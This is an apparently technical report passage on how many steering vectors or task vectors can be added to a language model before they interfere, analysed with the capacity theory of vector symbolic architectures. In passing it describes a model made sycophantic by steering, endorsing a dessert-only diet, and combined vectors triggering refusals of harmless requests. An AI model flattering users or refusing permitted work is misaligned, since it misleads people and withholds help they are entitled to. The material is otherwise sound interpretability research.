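# Capacity and interference limits on combining steering vectors and task vectors

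## Steering vectors, task vectors and vector symbolic architectures

Steering vectors and task vectors are lists of numbers that engineers add to a trained language model to change its behaviour. A steering vector is added to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text, whereas a task vector is added to its weights, the numbers fixed by training. An engineer who has one vector for honesty and another for brevity can try to get both behaviours by adding both vectors, without further training. This practice, called additive composition, raises the question of how many vectors can be added before they interfere with each other's effects.

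Vector symbolic architectures (VSAs), first developed around 1990, represent symbols as long random vectors and store several symbols in one vector by adding them. Researchers have already calculated the capacity of VSAs, meaning the largest number of vectors that can be added together while a stated share of the symbols can still be recovered correctly. Whether those calculations apply to language models depends on how closely adding steering vectors or task vectors resembles adding symbol vectors.

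### The residual stream

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running vector at each token position as a residual stream. It is simply the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far:

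$$x_{\ell} = x_0 + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_{\ell}$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding and $o_k$ is the output of layer $k$. Attention layers move information between token positions, and the layers between them transform the vector at a single position. Both kinds of layer "read" the stream by rescaling the vector and then taking a linear projection, which is a set of dot products with learned directions. They "write" by adding their result back to the stream. A contribution persists until a later layer adds its negative, which is why *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares the stream to a shared memory.

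The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that far more neurons communicate through the stream than it has dimensions, so their outputs already have to share dimensions before anyone adds a steering vector.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is usually the model's mean activation on examples that show a behaviour minus its mean activation on examples that do not. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies the same tools to a network for particle physics, describes this difference of means as the most common construction for language models. Alternatives include the Fisher criterion, which looks for a direction that separates the two means while keeping the spread within each set small.

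Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, gave the recipe a form that many later papers build on. They took multiple-choice questions, mostly from existing evaluation datasets, in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite, and they fed each question to the model twice, once with each answer letter at the end. Their vector is the average difference at the position of that letter:

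$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_L(p_i, c_i^{+}) - a_L(p_i, c_i^{-})\right]$$

where $a_L$ is the residual stream at layer $L$, $p_i$ is a question, and $c_i^{+}$ and $c_i^{-}$ are its two answers. The two prompts in a pair differ by one letter, so most of what the question itself contributes cancels. Averaging over hundreds of pairs then reduces the noise that remains.

To steer, one multiplies the vector by a steering strength $\alpha$ and adds it to the residual stream at the chosen layer while the model writes:

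$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive strength pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative one pushes it away. Panickssery and colleagues illustrate this with sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When they added the sycophancy vector, their model called eating only dessert at every meal a great idea. When they subtracted it, the model declined to recommend the diet. They applied the vector at every token position after the user's prompt.

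Papers define the steering strength $\alpha$ differently, so a value of 4 can be mild in one set-up and overwhelming in another. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw difference by $\alpha$, and the length of that difference varies between behaviours. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) first scales every vector to length one, so $\alpha$ alone sets the size of the push. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of the activation's length at each token.

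Steering with several vectors at once extends the formula in the plainest way, $h' = h + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_n v_n$.

### Task vectors, in weights and in context

A task vector comes from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on data for one task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined it as the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before:

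$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

The subtraction runs over every weight, so a model with seven billion weights has task vectors with seven billion entries, where a steering vector for the same model has a few thousand. Adding $\tau$ back to the original model at full strength reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. The interesting uses start when one departs from that. Subtracting the vector of a model fine-tuned on toxic comments is a way to make the original model less toxic. Adding the vectors of several tasks is a way to get one model that performs them all:

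$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda(\tau_1 + \tau_2 + \dots + \tau_n)$$

Ilharco and colleagues choose the scaling factor $\lambda$ by trying values on held-out data. Other work, such as *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), gives each task its own factor $\lambda_i$, which makes the formula match the one for several steering vectors term by term. The wider field is called model merging, which Crisostomi describes in *Model Merging* (2026) as combining independently trained networks directly in weight space, with little or no further optimisation. Unlike steering, merging produces an ordinary model that needs no extra computation to run, but each new mixture of tasks requires a different set of weights.

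The literature also uses "task vector" for an activation vector that represents a task a language model has inferred from examples in its prompt. For instance, a model that sees "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" can answer "Yellow" without having been trained on that exercise, an ability known as in-context learning. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, located the inferred task in a single activation vector. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query ("Plum"), copied the residual stream at the last arrow in a middle layer, and pasted the copy over the activation at the same place in a new prompt that held only a query and an arrow. They took the name from Ilharco and colleagues, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Related work from the same period used the names "function vectors" and "in-context vectors" (*Understanding Task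 Vectors in In-Context Learning*, 2025).

Such an in-context task vector, like a steering vector, acts on activations and leaves the weights unchanged. It carries a rule for turning inputs into outputs, whereas a steering vector carries a tendency, and researchers often apply it differently. Hendel and colleagues replace an activation, so a second replacement at the same position would overwrite the first. Summing task vectors requires an additive method. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) uses one, averaging the activations at the arrows over many prompts for one task and adding the average to the activations of a prompt without examples. This method doesn't subtract a second average, so the vectors for two different tasks may also share whatever all such prompts have in common.

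### Vector symbolic architectures

In *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Gayler introduced the name "vector symbolic architectures" and tried to show that networks of simple units can handle the structured combinations found in language. These architectures differ in detail, but they all use long random vectors, one for each symbol, and two operations for combining them (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021, *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*).

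The overlap of two vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and zero when they are orthogonal. A space of $D$ dimensions can hold only $D$ mutually orthogonal vectors, but the number of nearly orthogonal vectors it can hold grows exponentially with $D$. Vectors drawn at random are almost always nearly orthogonal, so a designer can introduce a new symbol by drawing a random vector without checking it against the others.

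A small example shows the operations. It uses three currencies as symbols and two countries as keys, after an illustration by Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*. Their vectors have 4,096 entries. Eight are enough to follow the arithmetic by hand, with + for 1 and − for −1:

| Vector | Entries |
|---|---|
| krone | + − + + − − + − |
| peso | + + − + − + + − |
| dollar | − − + − + + + − |
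| Denmark (key) | − + + − + − − + |
| Mexico (key) | − + − + + + − − |

Bundling is addition. The bundle krone + peso is (2, 0, 0, 2, −2, 0, 2, −2), which is similar to both krone and peso. To find out what a bundle contains, one takes a readout, the dot product of the bundle with the vector of interest. The readouts are 10 for krone, 10 for peso and −2 for dollar. Each of these vectors has a dot product of 8 with itself, so if they were orthogonal, the readouts would be 8, 8 and 0. The difference is crosstalk, the part of a readout that comes from the other vectors in the sum. Krone and peso have a dot product of 2 with each other, which adds 2 to each of their readouts. Dollar is not in the bundle, but its dot product with peso gives it a readout of −2.

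A bundle has no record of grouping or order. It also cannot hold the same symbol twice as two separate things, because, in Gayler's example, star + star is just 2 star. For structure one needs binding, which combines a vector with a key so that the result resembles neither. In the variant used here, binding means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. Multiplying by the same key again undoes it, since every entry of a key squares to 1. The statement "Denmark has the krone and Mexico has the peso" becomes

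$$t = (\text{Denmark} \times \text{krone}) + (\text{Mexico} \times \text{peso})$$

Reading the currencies straight from $t$ gives almost nothing. Multiplying $t$ by a key first brings the right one forward:

| Vector examined | krone | peso | dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| krone + peso | 10 | 10 | −2 |
| $t$ | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| $t$ × Denmark | 10 | 2 | −2 |
| $t$ × Mexico | 2 | 10 | −2 |

The vector $t$ × Denmark is (2, 0, 2, 0, −2, −2, 2, 0), which is the krone vector plus crosstalk from the other pair. The last step, cleanup, compares this noisy vector with every stored vector and replaces it with the nearest one. This gives VSAs a characteristic pattern of failure, in which crosstalk has no effect on the answer until another symbol's readout exceeds the correct symbol's, at which point the answer is wrong.

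*Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) distinguishes two readout tasks, classification and detection. In classification, a symbol is known to be present and the readout must identify it. In detection, there may be no symbol, so the readout must also clear a threshold, and it can either miss a symbol that is present or report one that is absent. A sum of steering vectors is closer to detection, since each behaviour may or may not be wanted.

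### The analogy, and what it should predict

Bundles, combinations of steering vectors and combinations of task vectors all have the same formula, a weighted sum. For activations, the similarity goes beyond the formula, because hidden states may themselves be bundles. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, state a hypothesis behind much research on the internals of language models, that a hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. They argue that bundling alone cannot keep track of which word fills which position, and they propose a form of binding to represent this. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Attention as Binding*, interprets the whole transformer in these terms, with the residual stream as the bundle and attention as a soft kind of unbinding.

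If steering is bundling, the effect of each vector should follow from its readout. For steering vectors of length one, the readout of vector $j$ after steering is

$$h' \cdot v_j = \alpha_j + \sum_{i \neq j} \alpha_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j) + h \cdot v_j$$

The first term is the intended push and the sum is crosstalk. The last term is what the activation already contained in that direction, and it has no counterpart in a VSA that starts from an empty memory. Later layers take dot products with the residual stream, so the model performs something like this readout, though the directions it uses may not be the steering vectors.

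The resemblance may not be close enough. Dhayalkar calls it approximate, since the vectors a model learns are not properly orthogonal and single components often serve several functions. Steering vectors are also derived from data rather than drawn at random, so related behaviours may well give related vectors. A transformer has no dedicated cleanup step, so crosstalk that a VSA would discard can pass through the remaining layers. The analogy is looser still for task vectors, because nobody reads a merged model by taking dot products with its weights. Its inputs pass through all the added weight changes at once, including those made for other tasks. Plain steering and plain task arithmetic also don't use keys, so both lack binding, the VSA operation that keeps items apart.

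The test of crosstalk theory is whether it predicts interference, which is any difference between the effect of combined vectors and the effects each has alone. Suppose an operator adds vectors for honesty, brevity and a formal tone. A wanted behaviour might weaken, so that replies are longer than with the brevity vector alone at the same strength. This case is closest to the theory, in which negative crosstalk lowers a readout. With enough vectors in the sum, some readout should fall too low.

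The output as a whole may also degrade, into repetition, broken grammar or wrong answers to questions the model used to get right. This has no counterpart in a VSA, where the sum is used only for retrieval. In a language model, the rest of the network takes $h'$ as input, and an unusually long or unfamiliar vector could disrupt its computation even if all three readouts were perfect.

Adding the three vectors may also cause an unwanted behaviour that none of them was meant to produce, such as refusing harmless requests. This corresponds to the readout for dollar in the currency example, which was nonzero although dollar was not in the sum. Kleyko and colleagues note that crosstalk counts as noise only as long as it matches none of the known vectors. The designer of a VSA chooses those vectors, but in a language model they are all the directions to which the later layers respond, and the operator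 has no list of them.

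## How many vectors a sum can hold

A short calculation gives the capacity of a sum of random vectors. In the notation of Frady and colleagues, $N$ is the number of dimensions, $M$ is the number of vectors in the sum, and $D$ (which stood for dimensions above) is the number of candidates from which those vectors are drawn. For steering, $M$ would be the number of vectors an operator adds, and $D$ the number of behaviours whose readouts must be correct.

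### Signal and crosstalk

Let each candidate be a list of $N$ entries, with a coin toss deciding whether each entry is +1 or −1. Adding $M$ candidates gives $x = \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_M$. The readout of one of them is

$$\phi_j \cdot x = \phi_j \cdot \phi_j + \sum_{m \neq j} \phi_j \cdot \phi_m = N + \text{crosstalk}$$

The signal is exactly $N$ because every entry squares to 1, and it doesn't depend on how many vectors the sum contains. Each crosstalk term adds up $N$ products that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its average is zero, its variance is $N$, and its typical size, the standard deviation, is $\sqrt{N}$. In 4,096 dimensions, the signal is 4,096, and each other vector typically adds or subtracts about 64.

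The contributions of different vectors have independent signs, so they partly cancel. Their variances add up, which gives crosstalk from $M-1$ other vectors a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(M-1)N}$. A candidate that is absent from the sum has no signal and receives crosstalk from all $M$ vectors, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{MN}$. Beyond a few vectors the difference between $M-1$ and $M$ is negligible, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

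$$s = \frac{N}{\sqrt{MN}} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{M}}$$

Quadrupling the number of vectors $M$ halves $s$. If $M$ grows in proportion to the number of dimensions $N$, $s$ stays constant, so doubling the dimensions doubles the capacity.

Frady and colleagues found that the same ratio holds for vectors whose entries are Gaussian, complex, or mostly zero, because these changes scale signal and noise together. They also showed that adding white noise with variance $\sigma^2$ per entry changes the ratio to $s = \sqrt{N/(M+\sigma^2)}$, so the noise lowers the ratio as much as $\sigma^2$ extra vectors would. The activation in the residual stream before steering would contribute to $\sigma^2$, provided that it acts like random noise in the readouts.

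### Picking the best candidate

In the classification task of Frady and colleagues, the sum stores a sequence of symbols, each bound to its position. Each position holds exactly one symbol, and after unbinding, the largest of the $D$ readouts determines which one.

Each readout is a sum of $N$ small independent terms, so it approximately follows a normal distribution. In units of the noise, the wrong candidates scatter around 0 and the correct one around $s$, all with standard deviation 1. Suppose the correct readout comes out at $s+h$. A single wrong candidate falls below it with probability $\Phi(h+s)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $x$. All $D-1$ wrong candidates fall below it with probability $[\Phi(h+s)]^{D-1}$. Averaging over $h$ gives the retrieval accuracy:

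$$p_{\text{corr}} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{dh}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-h^2/2}\, \left[\Phi(h+s)\right]^{D-1}$$

At $s = 0$ the integral equals $1/D$, the accuracy of a random guess. Frady and colleagues ran simulations for several kinds of VSA and many values of $N$, $M$ and $D$, and the accuracy they measured closely matched the integral.

For more than two candidates the integral has no simple solution, but there is a good approximation when errors are rare. The difference between the correct readout and one wrong readout has mean $s$ and variance 2. A particular wrong candidate therefore wins with probability $Q(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $Q(x) = 1 - \Phi(x)$. A standard bound, $Q(x) \le \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-x^2/2}$, turns this into at most $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-s^2/4}$. Treating the $D-1$ comparisons as independent and adding up their small error probabilities gives the total error rate $\varepsilon$:

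$$\varepsilon \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(D-1)\,e^{-s^2/4} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s^2 = 4\left[\ln(D-1) - \ln(2\varepsilon)\right]$$

Language models with about seven billion weights commonly have a width of 4,096 dimensions. With $N = 4{,}096$, 1,000 candidates and an error rate of 1%, $s^2 = 4(6.91 + 3.91) = 43.3$, and $M = N/s^2$ is about 95.

This figure is conservative. Frady and colleagues also give a tighter approximation, which yields a capacity of about 113, and evaluating the integral numerically yields about 125. Accuracy declines gradually beyond that point. With 200 vectors in the sum, about 11% of the slots are wrong, and with 400 about half are, compared with 99.9% for blind guessing. A capacity figure therefore means little without its error rate. The number of candidates, $D$, matters much less because it enters through a logarithm. Raising $D$ from a thousand to a million lowers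 the conservative figure from 95 to 58.

### Deciding what is present

Steering is closer to detection, because a sum of steering vectors has no slots and behaviours nobody asked for must stay absent. In *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020) analyse a simple detection rule that computes a readout for every candidate and counts the candidate as present if its readout is at least half the signal.

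In units of the noise, the threshold lies at $s/2$. A mistake happens when crosstalk pushes a present vector down by more than $s/2$ or lifts an absent one by as much, so each readout is wrong with probability $Q(s/2)$. The probability of at least one mistake among $D$ readouts is at most $D \cdot Q(s/2)$. This is the union bound, and it holds even if the mistakes are not independent. With the same bound on $Q$ as before,

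$$\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}D\,e^{-s^2/8} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s^2 = 8\left[\ln D - \ln(2\varepsilon)\right]$$

For 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 candidates and $\varepsilon$ = 1%, $s^2$ is 86.6 and $M$ is about 47. Using exact values of $Q$ raises $M$ to about 56.

Detection has half the capacity of classification because its margin for error is smaller. In classification, the two readouts lie $s$ apart and their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the margin is $0.71s$ standard deviations. In detection, a readout is only $0.5s$ from the threshold. Capacity scales with the square of the margin, which gives the factor of two.

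The 1% also means something different in each calculation. In classification it is the chance of a mistake in one slot, so a sum of 95 symbols would contain about one mistake on average. In detection it is the chance of at least one mistake in a thousand decisions. Requiring a 99% chance that all slots are right would lower the classification figure from 95 to about 68.

Unlike detection, steering usually changes a behaviour by degrees, with no known threshold. The useful quantity is therefore the typical size of crosstalk relative to the signal, $1/s = \sqrt{M/N}$. This ratio is about 11% for 47 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions and about 5% for ten. If steering vectors were random and equally strong, crosstalk would barely change the strength of any one behaviour at the number of vectors an operator is likely to use.

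### Proofs and simulations

The calculations so far assume that readouts follow a normal distribution. Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, proved bounds that do not need this assumption. They describe a set as a list of $D$ zeros and ones, with a one for every member, and the sum as the result of multiplying this list by a random matrix with $N$ rows. According to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a matrix approximately preserves lengths, and therefore also dot products. The true dot product between the set and a single candidate is either 1 or 0, so an estimate that is off by less than a half gives the right answer after rounding. The error of the estimate grows with the length of the list, $\sqrt{M}$, and shrinks with $\sqrt{N}$. It follows that

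$$N = O\!\left(M \log \frac{D}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

dimensions are enough to answer all $D$ membership questions correctly, except with probability $\varepsilon$. The detection formula above has the same form, $N = 8M\ln(D/2\varepsilon)$, with the constant filled in.

Some VSAs save memory by rounding every entry of the finished sum to +1 or −1. Clarkson and colleagues obtained a bound of the same order for these. For large $M$, the probability that an entry of the rounded sum matches the corresponding entry of a given member exceeds chance by only $1/\sqrt{2\pi M}$. This multiplies $s^2$ by $2/\pi$, so rounding once at the end reduces capacity by a little over a third.

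Rounding after every addition is far more destructive. Suppose one starts with a single vector, adds a second, rounds to signs, adds a third, rounds again, and so on. Where the running vector and the new one agree, rounding keeps the shared entry. Where they disagree, the sum is zero and a coin toss decides. Every addition therefore halves the first vector's advantage over chance, and Clarkson and colleagues show that after $r$ vectors an entry still agrees with the first one with probability

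$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^r}$$

This is 75% after two vectors and 53% after five. After seven, the overlap between the result and the first vector is 1/64, which is typical of two unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions. A single sum of the same width would hold dozens of vectors if it were rounded only at the end. Frady and colleagues describe a milder kind of forgetting, in which a network shrinks its running total by a constant factor before each addition, so the oldest items fade first. Steering vectors are simply added to the residual stream, so neither effect applies when an operator adds several at one layer. Both effects are a reason for caution about procedures that compress the total between additions.

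Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020), in *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, measured the capacity of eleven VSAs by simulation. For each one, they generated 1,000 random vectors, bundled between 2 and 50 of them, and retrieved the same number by choosing the vectors most similar to the bundle. They varied the number of dimensions from 4 to 1,156 and repeated each setting ten times. Like detection, this task has no slots, but it is easier because the number of members is known. The number of dimensions needed for 99% accuracy grew approximately linearly with the number of bundled vectors, as the theory predicts. With the bundle fixed at ten vectors, the collection of candidates could grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as the logarithm of $D$ in the formulas implies.

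Of the eleven designs, dense binary vectors needed the most dimensions, real-valued ones slightly fewer, and complex-valued and sparse binary ones the fewest. These differences do not necessarily contradict a single formula for $s$, because several of the designs do more than add. The dense binary ones round their sums, and the sparse ones combine vectors with a logical OR. The differences also partly reflect how dimensions are counted, since Schlegel and colleagues count a complex entry as one dimension and Frady and colleagues count it as two numbers. In *Hypervectors from Optical Disorder (2026)*, which used optical hardware to generate vectors, the number of pairs that could be stored reliably also rose roughly in proportion to the vectors' dimension.

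Frady and colleagues trained a network of 1,000 linear neurons to recall letters from a sequence, and its performance rose to the level predicted for random vectors but no higher. They trained the vectors for writing letters into the memory and those for reading them out, but kept the matrix that marks positions random and fixed. Training for too long made performance worse at low accuracies.

However, this result depends on the task. With 27 possible characters and up to 500 positions, the network had to distinguish 13,500 combinations in 1,000 dimensions, so most of their vectors had to overlap. An operator with 20 steering vectors in 4,096 dimensions has ample room to make all 20 orthogonal. The experiment is therefore not evidence that random steering vectors would work as well as deliberately chosen ones.

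### Vectors that are not random

Steering vectors come from data, so their overlaps may not have independent signs. If all the contributions to a readout have the same sign, nothing cancels, and crosstalk grows with $M$ instead of $\sqrt{M}$. The largest overlap between any two candidates is enough to give a guarantee that covers this case.

Scale all vectors to length one, and let no two candidates have an overlap above $\mu$ or below $-\mu$. In a sum of $M$ vectors, a present vector has a signal of 1 and loses at most $\mu$ to each of the $M-1$ others. An absent vector gains at most $\mu$ from each of the $M$ vectors in the sum. Hence

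$$\text{present} \ge 1 - (M-1)\mu, \qquad \text{absent} \le M\mu$$

Every present vector has a higher readout than every absent one if $1 - (M-1)\mu > M\mu$, which rearranges to

$$M < \frac{1+\mu}{2\mu}$$

A threshold of $(1+\mu)/2$ then separates the two groups for every permitted $M$. The currencies in the earlier example had a largest overlap of 2/8, or 0.25, which gives a limit of 2.5, so any two of them can share a bundle. The readouts in that example were consistent with this, at 10 for each of the two members and −2 for the dollar. The limit is 50 vectors at an overlap of 0.01, five at 0.1 and two at 0.3.

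No better limit follows from $\mu$ alone. One can construct vectors so that the members of the sum overlap by $-\mu$ with one another and by $+\mu$ with an absent candidate. The readouts for the members and the absent candidate then become equal exactly at the limit the formula gives.

Thomas and colleagues call $\mu$ the incoherence of the set of candidates. They fix the threshold at half the signal and prove that retrieval is perfect if $\mu < 1/(2M)$, or $M < 1/(2\mu)$. The limit derived above is larger by exactly half a vector because its threshold is slightly higher. They also allow for other content in the sum. If that content changes each readout by at most $\rho$, relative to a signal of 1, the condition becomes $\rho + M\mu < \tfrac{1}{2}$. Anything already in the residual stream would therefore reduce the same margin that crosstalk does.

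Bounding the largest overlap among random vectors makes it possible to compare the worst-case bound with the average-case result. Thomas and colleagues show that the probability of any overlap reaching $\mu$ among $D$ random vectors is at most $D^2 e^{-\mu^2 N/2}$. For 1,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, all overlaps are below 0.095 with 99% probability. When they are, detection is correct for every set of up to five vectors. They also consider a single set fixed before the vectors are drawn. For that set, the probability that crosstalk reaches half the signal for any absent candidate is at most $2D\,e^{-N/(8M)}$. Keeping this bound at 1% allows 41 vectors, which is close to the earlier figure of 47 and does not rely on a normal approximation.

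| Candidates in 4,096 dimensions | The guarantee covers | Vectors in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random vectors | one set, fixed in advance, with 99% probability | 41 |
| 1,000 random vectors | every set, with 99% probability | 5 |
| 262,144 vectors from an error-correcting code | every set | 16 |
| 1,000 orthogonal vectors | every set | 1,000 |

The top two rows concern the same vectors. Most sets of, say, 20 would work, because crosstalk nearly always cancels. But there are so many sets of 20 that in some of them the overlaps may have the same sign and add up, and a guarantee for every set must cover those sets too. The required number of dimensions grows in proportion to $M$ in the average case and to $M^2$ in the worst case.

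The code in the third row comes from *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* by Deng and Raviv (2025), which combines two classical error-correcting codes to keep all overlaps small. They also quote the limit $(1+\mu)/(2\mu)$, written in terms of the code's parameters. With the parameters chosen here, no overlap exceeds 1/32, so the designed code triples the guaranteed number. It also offers 262 times as many candidates. The last row is possible because there are fewer candidates than dimensions. For a short list of behaviours, the limit therefore comes from how much the vectors happen to overlap, and the space has room for many more.

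Which guarantee applies to steering depends on how people choose the combinations. The average-case result assumes that the choice is independent of the vectors. But an operator computes the vectors once and then combines those that suit a purpose, and behaviours that serve the same purpose may well have overlapping vectors. If they do, the figure of 47 is too optimistic. The worst-case bound may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest and has the most harmful sign. The operator can avoid both assumptions by calculating all the overlaps and adding up the crosstalk for the chosen combination.

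Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* that better dot-product readouts cannot avoid the quadratic growth once there are enough candidates. They give each feature of a text, such as being about dogs, one vector that represents it and a separate vector, the probe, that reads it. About $M^2 \log D$ dimensions are enough to read all $D$ features accurately in any text where at most $M$ are active, and nearly as many are necessary for any choice of vectors and probes. With too few dimensions, some probe must respond slightly to at least $2M$ other features. At least $M$ of those responses have the same sign, so a text in which $M$ of those same-sign features are active produces a wrong readout.

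Adding a bias and an activation function to each probe barely changes the quadratic requirement. A decoder that searches for the sparsest combination of features consistent with the activation needs only about $M \log(D/M)$ dimensions. A transformer layer starts with dot products, so the quadratic requirement applies to what it can read directly. But several layers together might approximate the decoder.

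Garg and colleagues also show that crosstalk depends on the overlap between one feature's vector and another feature's probe, rather than on the overlap between the representing vectors. They construct a case in which all the representing vectors point in nearly the same direction and the readouts are still accurate, because the probes do not respond to the component that the vectors share. This is no longer possible when the vectors and probes all have lengths close to one, but language models need not meet that condition. Two steering vectors with a large overlap may therefore interfere very little if later layers do not respond to the component they share, and two orthogonal ones may interfere strongly if a later layer reads a direction that overlaps with both.

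## What the capacity formulas predict for steering vectors

The capacity formulas assume that the vectors are random and independent, that they have equal weights, that the sum contains nothing else, that a linear readout followed by cleanup retrieves the contents, and that success means retrieving the right vectors. None of these assumptions holds exactly for steering vectors. Some departures only change a number in the formulas, while others introduce effects that the formulas have no term for.

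### Overlapping vectors

Steering vectors are not independent random draws, because the examples used to compute them can share features. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction computed from limited data may also include features that occur alongside the intended one. If the honesty examples and the formality examples all happen to be long answers, both vectors will contain part of the direction for long answers and will overlap.

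Without the activation's own contribution, the earlier readout formula for steering vectors of length one gives behaviour $k$ a push of

$$r_k = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\rho_{jk}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the strength of vector $j$ and $\rho_{jk}$ is its overlap with vector $k$. An unrequested behaviour has no strength of its own, so its push consists entirely of crosstalk.

Suppose an operator adds $M$ vectors at strength 1, and every pair of vectors has overlap $\rho$. An unrequested behaviour then gets a push of $M\rho$. This matches the push from its own vector when $M = 1/\rho$, which means ten vectors at an overlap of 0.1 and four at 0.25. With random vectors in $N$ dimensions, the typical push is only $\sqrt{M/N}$, so matching a full vector in 4,096 dimensions takes around 4,096 vectors.

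| Overlap | Vectors that give an unrequested behaviour a full push | Worst-case limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2 |

The last column uses the earlier bound, $M < (1+\mu)/(2\mu)$, with $\mu$ set to the overlap. Its values are half as large because a behaviour counts as present in that bound once it gets about half of a full push.

When all overlaps have the same positive value $\rho$, crosstalk also strengthens the requested behaviours, to $1 + (M-1)\rho$. They stay $1-\rho$ stronger than the unrequested ones regardless of how many vectors are summed, so a VSA that picked the $M$ strongest candidates would never make a mistake. But when an operator steers with ten vectors at an overlap of 0.1, the requested behaviours get 1.9 times their intended push, and every unrequested behaviour with the same overlaps gets the full push intended for a requested one.

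Real overlaps vary in size and don't fully cancel. If they vary independently around an average $\bar\rho$ with standard deviation $\tau$, the push on an unrequested behaviour is about $M\bar\rho$, give or take $\tau\sqrt{M}$. With an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the two terms are equal at 25 vectors, and beyond that the average matters more. In a large sum, a small positive average can therefore do more harm than a much larger random scatter. Published overlaps differ widely. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports overlaps of at most 0.086 among five vectors, while *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports overlaps between 0.49 and 0.82 among three vectors taken at different layers.

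### Unequal strengths

Operators tune the strength of each vector, so the weights are rarely equal. For random vectors, the crosstalk in readout $k$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sum_{j\neq k}\alpha_j^2/N}$, the same as $\sum_{j\neq k}\alpha_j^2/\alpha_k^2$ other vectors of vector $k$'s strength would produce. A vector at strength 1 summed with nine vectors at strength 4 therefore gets as much crosstalk as it would from 144 vectors at strength 1, or about 19% of its own push in 4,096 dimensions. If all the overlaps are 0.1, the crosstalk is 3.6 times its own push. In both cases, the weakest vector in a sum has the most crosstalk relative to its own push.

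Tuning the strengths can also compensate for crosstalk. Because the pushes are linear in the strengths, the operator can solve for strengths that give every requested behaviour its intended push, provided that no vector is a linear combination of the others. With ten vectors at an overlap of 0.1, the solution is to lower every strength to 0.53. The unrequested behaviours still get a push of 0.53, and to remove it the operator would have to know about each of them and subtract its vector too.

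The same strength also has different effects at different layers. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports the size of each added vector relative to the typical scale of the residual stream at that layer, because this scale changes with depth and between architectures. This relative strength, $\eta$, is also needed to compare a steering vector with the activation it is added to.

### What the residual stream already contains

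A steering vector joins an activation that already represents the text. If this activation acts like white noise in the readouts, the earlier formula $s = \sqrt{N/(M+\sigma^2)}$ applies. Here, each vector has a squared length of $N$ and the noise has a squared length of $N\sigma^2$, so $\sigma^2$ is the squared ratio of their lengths. For steering vectors that are each $\eta$ times as long as the activation,

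$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

At $\eta = 0.1$, the activation counts as 100 extra vectors. The conservative detection formula gave a limit of 47 vectors in total for 1,000 candidates in 4,096 dimensions, so even a single steering vector would be too weak to detect reliably at this strength. At $\eta = 0.2$, the activation counts as 25 vectors, which leaves room for 22 steering vectors.

These figures probably overstate the problem, because they concern detecting a vector in one activation, while an operator usually cares about how the model's behaviour changes. The activation's own readout, $h \cdot v_k$, is present with or without steering, so it cancels in a before-and-after comparison if the response is linear. It also varies from token to token while the steering vector stays fixed, so some of it should average out over a long reply. This noise term matters more for whether a behaviour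 appears in every reply than for how often it appears on average.

Errors in the steering vectors themselves are harder to average out. Frady and colleagues also consider the case where each added item brings its own noise, which changes the ratio to $s = \sqrt{N/(M(1+\sigma^2))}$. This case fits steering vectors computed from few examples, because each one is the true direction plus its own error. If the error is random and has the same length as the true direction, $\sigma^2$ is 1 and capacity halves. More examples would reduce this random error, but they wouldn't remove a feature that all the examples share.

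### The number of usable dimensions

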